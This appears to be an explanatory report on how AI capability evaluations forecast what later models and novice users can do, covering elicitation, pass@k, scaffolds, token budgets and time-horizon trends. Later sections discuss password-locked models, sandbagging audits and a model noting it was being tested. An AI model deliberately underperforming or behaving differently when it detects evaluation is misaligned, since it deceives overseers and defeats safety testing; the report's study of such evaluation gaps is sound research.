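# How well AI capability evaluations predict what later systems and ordinary users can do

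## What an evaluation is asked to predict

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on new models. They give the model programming jobs, biology questions or hacking exercises and count how often it succeeds. The result describes one model on the day of the test, but companies and governments also use it to judge what cheaper and more widely available models will do in a year or two, and what people without special training will do with them. For instance, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with fixed scoring) among its indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

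Evaluators usually begin with frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. Often only the developer and a few selected partners can use such a model when it is tested. Access is widest for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify.

A model on its own turns an input into an output. To carry out a job with many steps, it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is one or more models together with the other components that make them usable. The distinction matters because the same model can do badly in one scaffold and well in another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that evaluation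 results in general may depend substantially on how testers configure the system and set up the test.

Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance out of a given model, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Testers rarely know whether they have reached that best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they got and the score that better elicitation would have produced. METR, a research organisation that tests whether AI models can act autonomously, gives advice on allowing for this gap in its guide to running evaluations.

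A score is evidence about a capability and needs interpreting. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully). Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a benchmark score as a measure of capability relies on a theory of what it means to be capable at the task, usually without stating it. They also found that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model that fails may lack the ability or the testers may have missed the prompt that would have brought it out. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do some dangerous task.

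### Predictive validity

Psychologists studied how to interpret test scores long before AI researchers did. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described a procedure that was already familiar. An investigator who wants to predict an outcome, called the criterion, gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion "on the same subjects", and computes the correlation between the two. If he takes both measurements at about the same time, he is studying concurrent validity, which matters when a quick test is meant to replace a slow one (their example is a multiple-choice spelling test in place of dictation). If he measures the criterion later, he is studying predictive validity, which is how closely the test result matches the outcome it is meant to forecast. The test need not resemble the outcome. Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer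 has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

Researchers have tested university entrance exams in this way. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) compared students' scores on the SAT and ACT, the two American admission tests, with their first-year grades at several highly selective colleges. Students with the top SAT score of 1600 earned a first-year average 0.43 points higher, on a 4-point scale, than students with 1200. The lower-scoring students were also five times as likely to get at least one grade of C+ or below. School grades were a much weaker predictor. Students with a perfect school average earned a first-year average only 0.1 points higher than students whose school average was 3.2. Friedman and colleagues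 also examined whether a given score meant the same for different groups, and found that students from poorer or less well-equipped backgrounds did not outperform better-off classmates with similar scores.

Colleges have grades only for the students they admitted, so the study could not measure how rejected applicants would have done. Similarly, when a company withholds a model because of a worrying test result, nobody finds out what the public would have done with it.

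Test makers routinely check how well their tests predict later performance. The makers of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, have run a predictive validity study every year since they first gave the test. LSAC's *Predictive Validity of the LSAT* summarises the 2013 and 2014 studies, which measured how well scores predicted students' grade averages in the first year of law school.

Salaudeen and colleagues take their definition of validity from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (latest edition 2014), the professional rulebook published jointly by the American associations for educational research, psychology and measurement in education (AERA, APA and NCME). It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, so it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying for what.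 In one of their examples, an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might conclude that it can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra, or that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. The same score supports the first conclusion fairly well and the second poorly, because the second goes much further beyond what was measured and therefore needs stronger evidence.

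AI evaluation has many tests but few criteria, meaning outcomes to check the scores against. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines predictive validity for AI much as a psychologist would, as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to research on AI systems slipping out of human control, but leaves out criterion validity on the grounds that no established gold-standard measures exist. That is hard to fault for loss of control, where waiting for the outcome would be dangerous. It is a weaker reason when the claim is that a free model will pass a certain test by next summer, because anyone can run the test then.

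Even when a criterion exists, Cronbach and Meehl warned, it may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist based his rating of a patient's rigidity partly on having seen the patient straighten a desk blotter. Counts of reported AI misuse have a similar weakness as a criterion, because they depend on who is looking and who is willing to report. Cronbach and Meehl also held that anyone forecasting behaviour in a new situation, where no correlation is on record, has to reason from some general attribute, which they called a construct. An evaluator who expects a model that solves hacking exercises to be good at attacking real networks is relying on the construct "skill at hacking", and the forecast is only as good as the assumption that the same skill serves for both.

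### A later model, a wider public, a less skilled user

An entrance exam is used to predict the later grades of the student who took it, but an AI evaluation is used to predict what a different model will do in the hands of people the evaluators have never met. That model may not exist yet and may come from another company. The evaluators may also have tested the best current model with expert help that ordinary users won't have.

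*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats outcomes such as performance and safety as depending on tasks, systems and users together. Its examples range from a single query to the state of the whole field years ahead. One predicts the accuracy of a language model before it is trained by using the amount of computing, the amount of data and the size of the model. Predicting how many hours a programming assistant will save a firm over six months requires details of the firm's tasks and of the people who will use it, which can't be learned from the model's training budget. Averages can also mislead. In another of the paper's examples, six self-driving cars all have the same average success rate of 62.5%, but some fail mainly on winding roads and some mainly in fog, so the average is of little help to passengers about to drive into foggy mountains.

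Between the test and the later world lie three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

One use of an evaluation is to predict how a later model will perform. Evaluators extend the trend in past models' scores, or they relate scores to something like training compute. They can test such a method with a backtest, in which they apply it to past data, using only what was known at the time, and compare its predictions with what happened.

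Another prediction concerns a capability's spread to a wider access tier, meaning a larger set of people who can use it. The tiers in this report are selected partners, paying customers, free users, anyone with a server and anyone with a home computer. The availability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance at a wider tier, and researchers can measure it from the record of past releases. The tiers are not strictly ordered by how many people they reach. A free chat service reaches far more people than an open-weight model that needs a costly server, but the company behind the service can refuse requests and close accounts, while anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model and run it without supervision. A forecast of "public availability" that does not specify which of these two it means omits a distinction that a government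 would want to know.

The last step is to a less skilled user. The user gap is the difference between what experts obtain from a model and what a given group of users obtains from the same model. The group has to be named because there is more than one kind of skill. A chemist who has never used an AI agent and a programmer who has never worked in a laboratory are both beginners at AI-assisted chemistry, but they will get stuck in different places. Uplift, a separate quantity, is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only the internet. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people working with it performed. If that holds generally, testing the model alone, however carefully, will not reliably predict what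 less skilled users can do with it.

An example with invented numbers separates two predictions that can be made from one evaluation. Experts test a restricted model on a set of difficult technical tasks this year. From the result, forecasters predict that within a year a free model will reach at least 50% on the same tasks when experts use it, and that novices using it will also reach 50%. A year later, the testers return to check both predictions.

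| Invented result | Model | Who uses it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | Restricted frontier model | Experts | 60% |
| Next year | Free model | Experts | 55% |
| Next year | Free model | Novices | 25% |
| Next year | None, web search only | Novices | 15% |

The free model scored 55% in expert hands, so the availability forecast of more than 50% was correct. Novices scored 25% with the same model, so the user forecast was 25 points too high. Had the forecasters said only that the capability would be "in everyone's hands", readers could have judged them right or wrong depending on which result they used. Next year's novice result is 35 points below this year's expert result, with 5 points due to the change of model and 30 to the user gap. The novices' uplift is 10 points, since they scored 15% with web search alone.

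The table doesn't show what experts can do without the model. If they complete 45% of the tasks unaided, the model accounts for 15 points of their original 60%, compared with the 10 points it adds for novices. The user gap can therefore be large even when the difference in uplift is small. Success rate is the better measure for judging what novices can accomplish, and uplift for judging how much the model contributes to it.

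The errors can also offset each other. If the next free model is stronger than expected but novices get less out of it than expected, a forecast of the novices' final score may be right even though both assumptions behind it were wrong.

### What makes a forecast checkable

After many announcements of a new AI capability, people predict that "this will soon be widespread." That prediction can't be proven wrong, because "soon" has no date, "this" has no measure, and "widespread" may mean that a free model exists, that ordinary people can succeed with it, or that many of them already use it. To be checkable, a forecast has to state at least a date, a measure of the capability, and which of these meanings of "widespread" it uses.

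- The measure and the threshold: which tasks, what counts as success, and how high a score has to be. Take the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues, writing in early 2026, gave the best systems a horizon of just over two hours on software tasks at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%. Without the success rate the number means very little.
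- The elicitation allowed and the limit on cost. Fifty attempts with a specially built scaffold may succeed where one attempt in a chat window fails.
- The access tier.
- The user group, with its training, its time and the help it may call on.
- Probabilities over dates, so that the forecast covers "later than expected" as well as "yes" and "no".
- Who decides the outcome, and what happens if nobody runs the test.

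Suppose the vague sentence was about AI that repairs security flaws in software. Here is one checkable version, again with invented details.

> An open-weight model will repair at least 50 of the 100 flaws in an unpublished test set. For each flaw, testers may use any public scaffold, three attempts and $10 of rented computing. The probability is 30% by 30 June 2027, 60% by 31 December 2027 and 85% by 31 December 2028. A named laboratory runs the test on each major open-weight release and publishes the result. If the laboratory stops testing before one of these dates, the forecast for that date is void.

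The makers keep the test set unpublished to avoid data contamination, since a model trained on the questions may score well from memory. This forecaster gives cumulative probabilities of 30% by the middle of 2027, 60% by the end of 2027, and 85% by the end of 2028, leaving 15% for later or never. Because the dates and numbers are fixed in advance, the forecast can later be graded with a scoring rule, a formula that compares probabilities with what happened.

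The forecast is silent about ordinary users, who need one of their own.

> Adults who have never worked as programmers, given a ready-made interface to such a model and four hours per flaw, will repair at least half of the flaws assigned to them from the same test set. The probability of this is 5% by 30 June 2027, 15% by 31 December 2027 and 40% by 31 December 2028. The same laboratory decides whether it has happened, based on a trial with at least 100 participants that the laboratory completes by the date in question. If it completes no such trial by then, the forecast for that date is void.

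Together, the two forecasts show what the forecaster believes about the user gap. If novices reach the threshold only with a model that has already reached it when testers use it, the probability for novices cannot exceed the probability for the model. Dividing the novice probability by the model probability then gives the chance that novices will have reached the threshold if the model has. For the end of 2027, that is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. Someone who thinks that a capable model makes its user's skill nearly irrelevant would put this chance close to 100%. That person and the forecaster may agree entirely about when the model will arrive, and only a trial with novices would settle their disagreement.

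## Measuring what the current model can do at its best

Suppose a team of specialists spends three weeks getting a model to exploit a difficult software flaw. They write a custom scaffold, let the model try twenty times and pay a large computing bill. Hardly anyone could repeat this today. A year later, somebody may have published a similar scaffold, computing may be cheaper, and the developer may have trained the next model to succeed at the first attempt. The specialists' result would then have been an early indication of what ordinary users could do.

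Something like this has already happened with scaffolds. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, hacking exercises that novices and fairly technical users couldn't complete with the chatbots of 2025 are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, a ready-made programming agent. Other kinds of elicitation may predict later results less well, depending on what the testers did and how much of it later training can build into the model.

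### The means of elicitation

Prompting takes fewer resources than other ways of getting a model's best performance. Testers can put a few solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting) or ask the model to reason in writing before it answers (chain of thought). In 2022, asking for written reasoning was an expert technique, but developers now train many models to do it by default.

A model can do more with tools than with text alone. With a calculator it gets long sums right, and with a search engine it can look up facts it never learned in training. If it can run code, it can check its own programs.

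Scaffolds vary widely in quality. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compared scaffolds that several models wrote for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, using 3,900 test items. Scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself added 0.17 to its score, and scaffolds by stronger models added far more. Elicitation of a fixed model can therefore improve, because next year's models will write better scaffolds for it.

Adding scaffolding can lower a model's performance. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared several designs on questions about where competing sellers should locate. One design added external deliberation that duplicated what a reasoning model already did internally, and the model performed worse. Another split the work into separate phases, which helped the reasoning model but hurt the simpler GPT-4.1-mini on all eight questions. Eight questions is a small sample, but the result is a good reason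 to try several scaffolds on each new model instead of reusing last year's.

Testers can also let the model attempt a task many times and keep the best result, chosen by an automatic check, a vote among the answers, or a second model that rates them. They can raise the token budget too, which is the limit on how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may read and write during a task.

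Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task. It changes the model's parameters, so testers need either the weights or the developer's cooperation.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Five extra points on a programming test and five on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023). The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

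An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C, where C is the compute used to train a model that is tested with the enhancement, and C′ is the estimated compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one that took five times as much compute to train, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which a small enhanced model had beaten a larger plain one. Such cases give a minimum for the gain. For instance, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken roughly 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

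The paper sorts the enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The table gives examples of each. The running cost is a multiple of what the model costs to use without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1× |
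| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, lower on others | None | 5× to 50× |
| Chain of thought (prompting) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80× |
| A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations (data) | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1× |

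"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as better prompting and tool use. Most of them improved benchmark performance by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, so far more people can afford these enhancements than can afford to train a frontier model.

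The figures are rough. Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in more than tools and compute, such as in their training data, and Davidson and colleagues were not very confident in any single estimate. Researchers also seldom publish enhancements that fail, which probably makes the typical gain look larger than it is. A gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't mean that an enhancement improves performance in general as much as 20 times the compute would. InstructGPT, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. Gains also vary with model size. Chain of thought tends to help larger models more, so a gain measured in 2022 is weak evidence of how much a 2026 model would gain.

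There are few later estimates. One is *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10 times more training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, on three science and mathematics benchmarks. That gain combines additional training with longer written reasoning, so it isn't an estimate for elicitation alone. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured compute-equivalent gains from training algorithms by training small versions of GPT-2 with and without various improvements. It distinguished improvements that help at every size from ones whose benefit depends on scale. Nobody seems to have done the same systematically for scaffolds and prompts on current models.

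### Many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of failing twenty times in a row, so its pass@20 is about 88%.

The formula holds for one task at a time, and applying it to an average success rate can greatly overestimate how many tasks a model will solve. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task, it will solve about 88 of them when given twenty attempts at each. If it always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the others, it will still solve only ten. Testers have to run each task repeatedly to tell these cases apart.

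They also have to estimate p from a limited number of runs, and putting the estimate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. The usual remedy is to run the task n times, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n include a success. With 2 successes in 20 runs, it gives 76% for ten attempts, while the simple formula gives 65%.

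Attempts in the real world may not be independent. If a network's defenders notice one attempted intrusion, that spoils the next attempt. Two attempts may also share a mistake if the second starts from notes from the first.

Even if the attempts are independent, someone has to recognise the right answer. At p = 0.10, twenty attempts produce on average two right answers and eighteen wrong ones. A programmer can test each version of a program, but someone asking for medical advice has no such check, and a majority vote will help only if the right answer is the most common one. Pass@k is therefore an upper limit on the user's success rate, reached only by picking a right answer whenever there is one.

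### Does training turn a late success into an early one?

Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If training did nothing else, the base model (the model before this training) would already solve, given many attempts, the problems the trained model solves in one. The base model's pass@k would then predict the trained model's first-attempt scores.

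Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely and added no new ones.

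Their results support using the base model's pass@256 to predict that training will raise the first-attempt score, but less so for predicting how high that score will be. Under all six training algorithms they compared, the trained model's first-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

In mathematics, some of the base models' late successes may have been lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used another model to check the written reasoning and counted a correct answer only if the reasoning was also sound. This excluded flawed solutions that had inflated the base model's score, but the trained model still scored high under the strictest version of the check. Yue and colleagues had checked reasoning by hand and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25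 hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved. They also saw the same pattern of late successes in programming, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because a wrong program almost never passes all the tests by luck.

The results are different for agents, which act over many steps and use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at every question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. On questions where a second search depended on the result of the first, the base model solved 77 out of 100 and the trained model 81. When the study's other kind of search question is included, the trained model solved ten problems that the base model could not and failed two that the base model had solved.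 Chance alone would produce such a split about 4% of the time, so training probably did expand what the model could solve, though only slightly. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three.

*KARL* (2026) found a larger effect in agents that search through documents. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the trained model's first attempt scored as well as the base model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the base model's best of sixteen. This is close to the mechanism the preview relies on, in which a trained model does in one attempt what the base model needed eight to do. The researchers took the best-of-sixteen result as evidence of new abilities, but sixteen attempts are few. Many of the base models that Yue and colleagues studied caught up only after tens or hundreds. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve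 in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found the trained agent ahead at every number of attempts tested.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether training adds abilities or only makes them more reliable depends on what the base model can already do. Qu suggests measuring two things before training: how often the model produces a complete solution, given many attempts, and how well it performs each component skill on its own. If both are high, training mostly raises the first-attempt score. If the model has the skills but rarely produces complete solutions, training may teach it to combine them, which also raises pass@k. If it lacks the skills too, it needs other training first.

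Qu tested the idea on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some had mastered every component and still didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough to start them improving. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations only in models that had the component skills, and otherwise amplified what the models could already do.

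*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tried to quantify this. In a small artificial world, the outcome depended on the expected number of batches containing a successful attempt that used the new behaviour, which one can estimate before training. The formula predicted outcomes for training set-ups that lay between the ones used to fit it, but failed for set-ups outside that range, including other model sizes, which forecasters nearly always need to predict.

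Help from a stronger model can also raise the limit. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger one's written reasoning (distillation) solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used such guidance only on problems at or beyond the edge of what the base model could solve, then applied reinforcement learning. First-attempt scores and pass@256 both rose for base models from three families.

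A high pass@k suggests that a later model could succeed more reliably, but it doesn't show how much more reliably or how soon. A pass@k of zero is much weaker evidence that later models will fail. Testers who see no success in 256 attempts can learn more by testing the component skills separately, since a model that has all of them may need only a little training to combine them.

Developers can also try to train a model to do without a scaffold what another model does with one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this by training student models on a scaffolded teacher. In every experiment, students the same size as the teacher performed worse than it did. The gap narrowed or closed with larger students, longer written reasoning or simpler scaffolds. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the gap. Under a standard but unproven assumption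 about computational complexity, a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that a model with only short written reasoning cannot. Today's scaffolded results are therefore a better guide to what a larger future model could do than to what a model of the same size could do without the scaffold.

### Token budgets

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used METR's method to measure AI models' time horizons at 50% success on hacking tasks. Its researchers estimated how long human experts need for each task and fitted a curve relating the model's success to that time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported in 2026 that the study used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

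Five times as many tokens thus gave a horizon 3.4 times as long. Lyptus also estimated that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a 3.4-fold increase takes about ten months, so the larger budget lengthened the horizon by as much as ten months of progress would. Anyone comparing two reports with different budgets could mistake the effect of the budget for progress. Unequal scaffolds can similarly distort comparisons of open and closed models.

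The larger figure may also reflect extra attempts. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study, attributes the 10.5 hours to re-running the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If that is right, those tasks got another attempt as well as a larger budget, and some of the gain comes from the extra attempt (a pass@k effect). Re-running every task at both budgets would separate the two effects. An earlier version of the project, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), allowed one attempt per task and listed this as a limitation. In June 2025, the best models it tested had a horizon of only 6 minutes.

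The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures their cyber time horizons. It acknowledges that this limit, together with a simple scaffold, artificially lowers the scores. Without the limit, the newest models complete nearly all of the tasks, the longest of which takes a human expert 12 hours, so AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The limit keeps the models comparable with one another, but makes the scores less informative about what the best models could do.

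The right token budget depends on whose use testers want to predict. A well-funded criminal group can pay for 10 million tokens per task many times over, while a free user may reach a usage limit within an hour. Testers can cover both cases by reporting success rates at several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, they haven't found the best the model can do. If it has levelled off, more tokens are unlikely to help unless the method changes too.

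### Recovering a hidden capability

Since testers rarely know a model's true best, some researchers hide an ability on purpose and try to get it back.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Since they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of that ability an elicitation method had failed to recover.

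Fine-tuning worked very well when the demonstrations were good. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, even some behind a different password. If the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, performance stayed lower no matter how many there were.

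When Greenblatt and colleagues had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, as long as the demonstrations weren't too poor. Fine-tuning is therefore least dependable where a model can do something that no available person can demonstrate. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned their search model on expert solutions to the same training problems they had used for reinforcement learning, and it then solved 73 of the 100 sequential questions, 4 fewer than before.

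*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that an ability a model hides because of its own goals may be harder to recover than one researchers hid with a password. In the study, one team prepared models that underperformed and another tried to detect them. There were ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such detection would succeed.

### Weak testing in practice

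Few researchers elicit with this much effort. Many use whatever model is cheap or convenient, at its default settings.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. It compared the tested models with the best public ones using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. That is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5.

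However, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate test dates for most papers, because only 18.4% of the papers they read in full gave one. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. This figure is safer, but researchers who record their test dates may also choose models more carefully. There is clearly a gap, but its size is uncertain.

Papers often left out settings too. Only 21.2% of the full texts that tested reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, a setting that can greatly change the results. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated that GPT-5.5 has a 50% time horizon of about 3 minutes without written reasoning, with an uncertainty range from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. With reasoning and tools, the somewhat older GPT-5.3 Codex reached a time horizon of hours in the Lyptus study. The tasks were different, so comparing the two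 figures doesn't show how much reasoning and tools help, but a reader who doesn't know the setting has little idea what the model could do.

Several modest weaknesses can add up to a serious one. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which nine choices, such as the model, the tools and the prompt, each retain 90% of the performance. If the losses multiply, only 39% remains, though in reality they may overlap or compensate for one another. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite 2024 work by METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agent tasks.

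The papers' results can still be correct for the models tested, but presenting a result about one model as a claim about all models is misleading. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a small model with reasoning turned off.

Professional evaluators often state the limits of their elicitation. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that GPT-5.2-Codex was strong at finding and exploiting individual flaws but couldn't carry out a full multi-stage operation. Irregular adds in *Model Evaluation* that other scaffolds and elicitation strategies may be necessary to find the model's upper limit. Forecasters should therefore not assume that the model would also fail with a different setup.

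### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's best performance is the highest score it can get with any combination of prompt, scaffold and settings that a given budget allows, so the score from any single combination is a lower bound.

A test score is a lower bound on the model's ability only if the scoring is sound. Data contamination, lucky guesses or flawed grading can lift a score above the model's real ability. With few tasks, luck can move the score in either direction. The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test.

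Testers can make the lower bound more informative by working harder. If three teams with different scaffolds and growing budgets all end up near 40%, the model's best is plausibly not far above that. This inference assumes that the model was not deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognised the test and sandbagged could give all three teams the same low score. The lower bound would still be true, but the model's actual ability could be any amount higher, and the teams' agreement would not be evidence against that.

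Sandbagging would also distort forecasts based on trends. If newer models sandbagged more than older ones, scores would level off while abilities kept rising, and forecasters would conclude that progress had slowed.

Fine-tuning can bring out performance that a model doesn't show when prompted, so it offers some protection against underestimating the model. The best evidence for this comes from experiments with password-locked models, though their locks may be unusually easy to open.

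Tests for sandbagging, like other tests, are less reliable if the model recognises them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found no sandbagging when it tested GPT-5.5 before its release. But SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*, citing the model's official documentation, reports that GPT-5.5 wrote in half of these tests that it was being tested. A model that would hold back in an ordinary evaluation might not do so when it recognises a test for sandbagging. GPT-5.5 may have recognised more than half of the tests, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

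## Forecasting later models from today's results

Forecasting from a test result requires an assumption about how models change. The simplest is that scores will keep rising at the pace of the past few years. Other methods assume that scores on many different tests depend on a few underlying abilities, so forecasters can use a model's results on easy tests to predict its results on hard ones.

### Extending a trend

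To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster lists past models with their release dates and scores, fits a line or curve, and reads off the value at a later date. Forecasters interested in the frontier keep only the models that set a record when they came out. The shape of the curve depends on the measure. A percentage can't rise past 100, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A time horizon has no ceiling, and the horizons METR has measured have grown roughly exponentially, so a single number, the doubling time, describes the trend:

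later horizon = earlier horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time in days).

METR gave GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes at 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 182 days later, on 5 February 2026. Horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A doubling time of 207 days gives 214 × 2^(182/207) minutes, or about 6.6 hours, for a leading model on that date. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which gives about 14.7 hours. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

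The forecast from the long-run trend was therefore 45% too low, and the one from the recent trend was 23% too high. The measured value implies a doubling time of about 104 days over that half-year. But nobody could have used the recent trend's 89-day doubling time in August 2025, because METR calculated it five months later. The data METR used included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which is partly why the recent trend fitted better.

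The comparison is also approximate. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and GPT-5's 214-minute estimate predates that correction. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the two predictions would be 5.2 and 11.8 hours, and the slow trend's prediction would still be too low.

A forecaster has to decide how far back the data should go. A longer record includes more models, so one unusually good or bad model matters less, but it averages in years when developers trained models differently. A shorter record is more up to date but much noisier. AISI faced this choice with its cyber time horizons, which it first estimated were doubling every 8 months and later revised to every 4.7 months. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 8 months grows 8-fold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold. AISI then reported in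 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that two newer models had exceeded even the faster trend. Progress may have sped up again, or these two models may be unusually good at hacking, and it will take more releases to tell which.

### Placing models on a common scale

A trend over dates treats all record-setting models from the same month alike. Researchers have long used a more direct predictor, the amount of computing that went into training. But developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computing, so a curve fitted to one model family (models of different sizes that a developer trains in the same way) may not hold for another.

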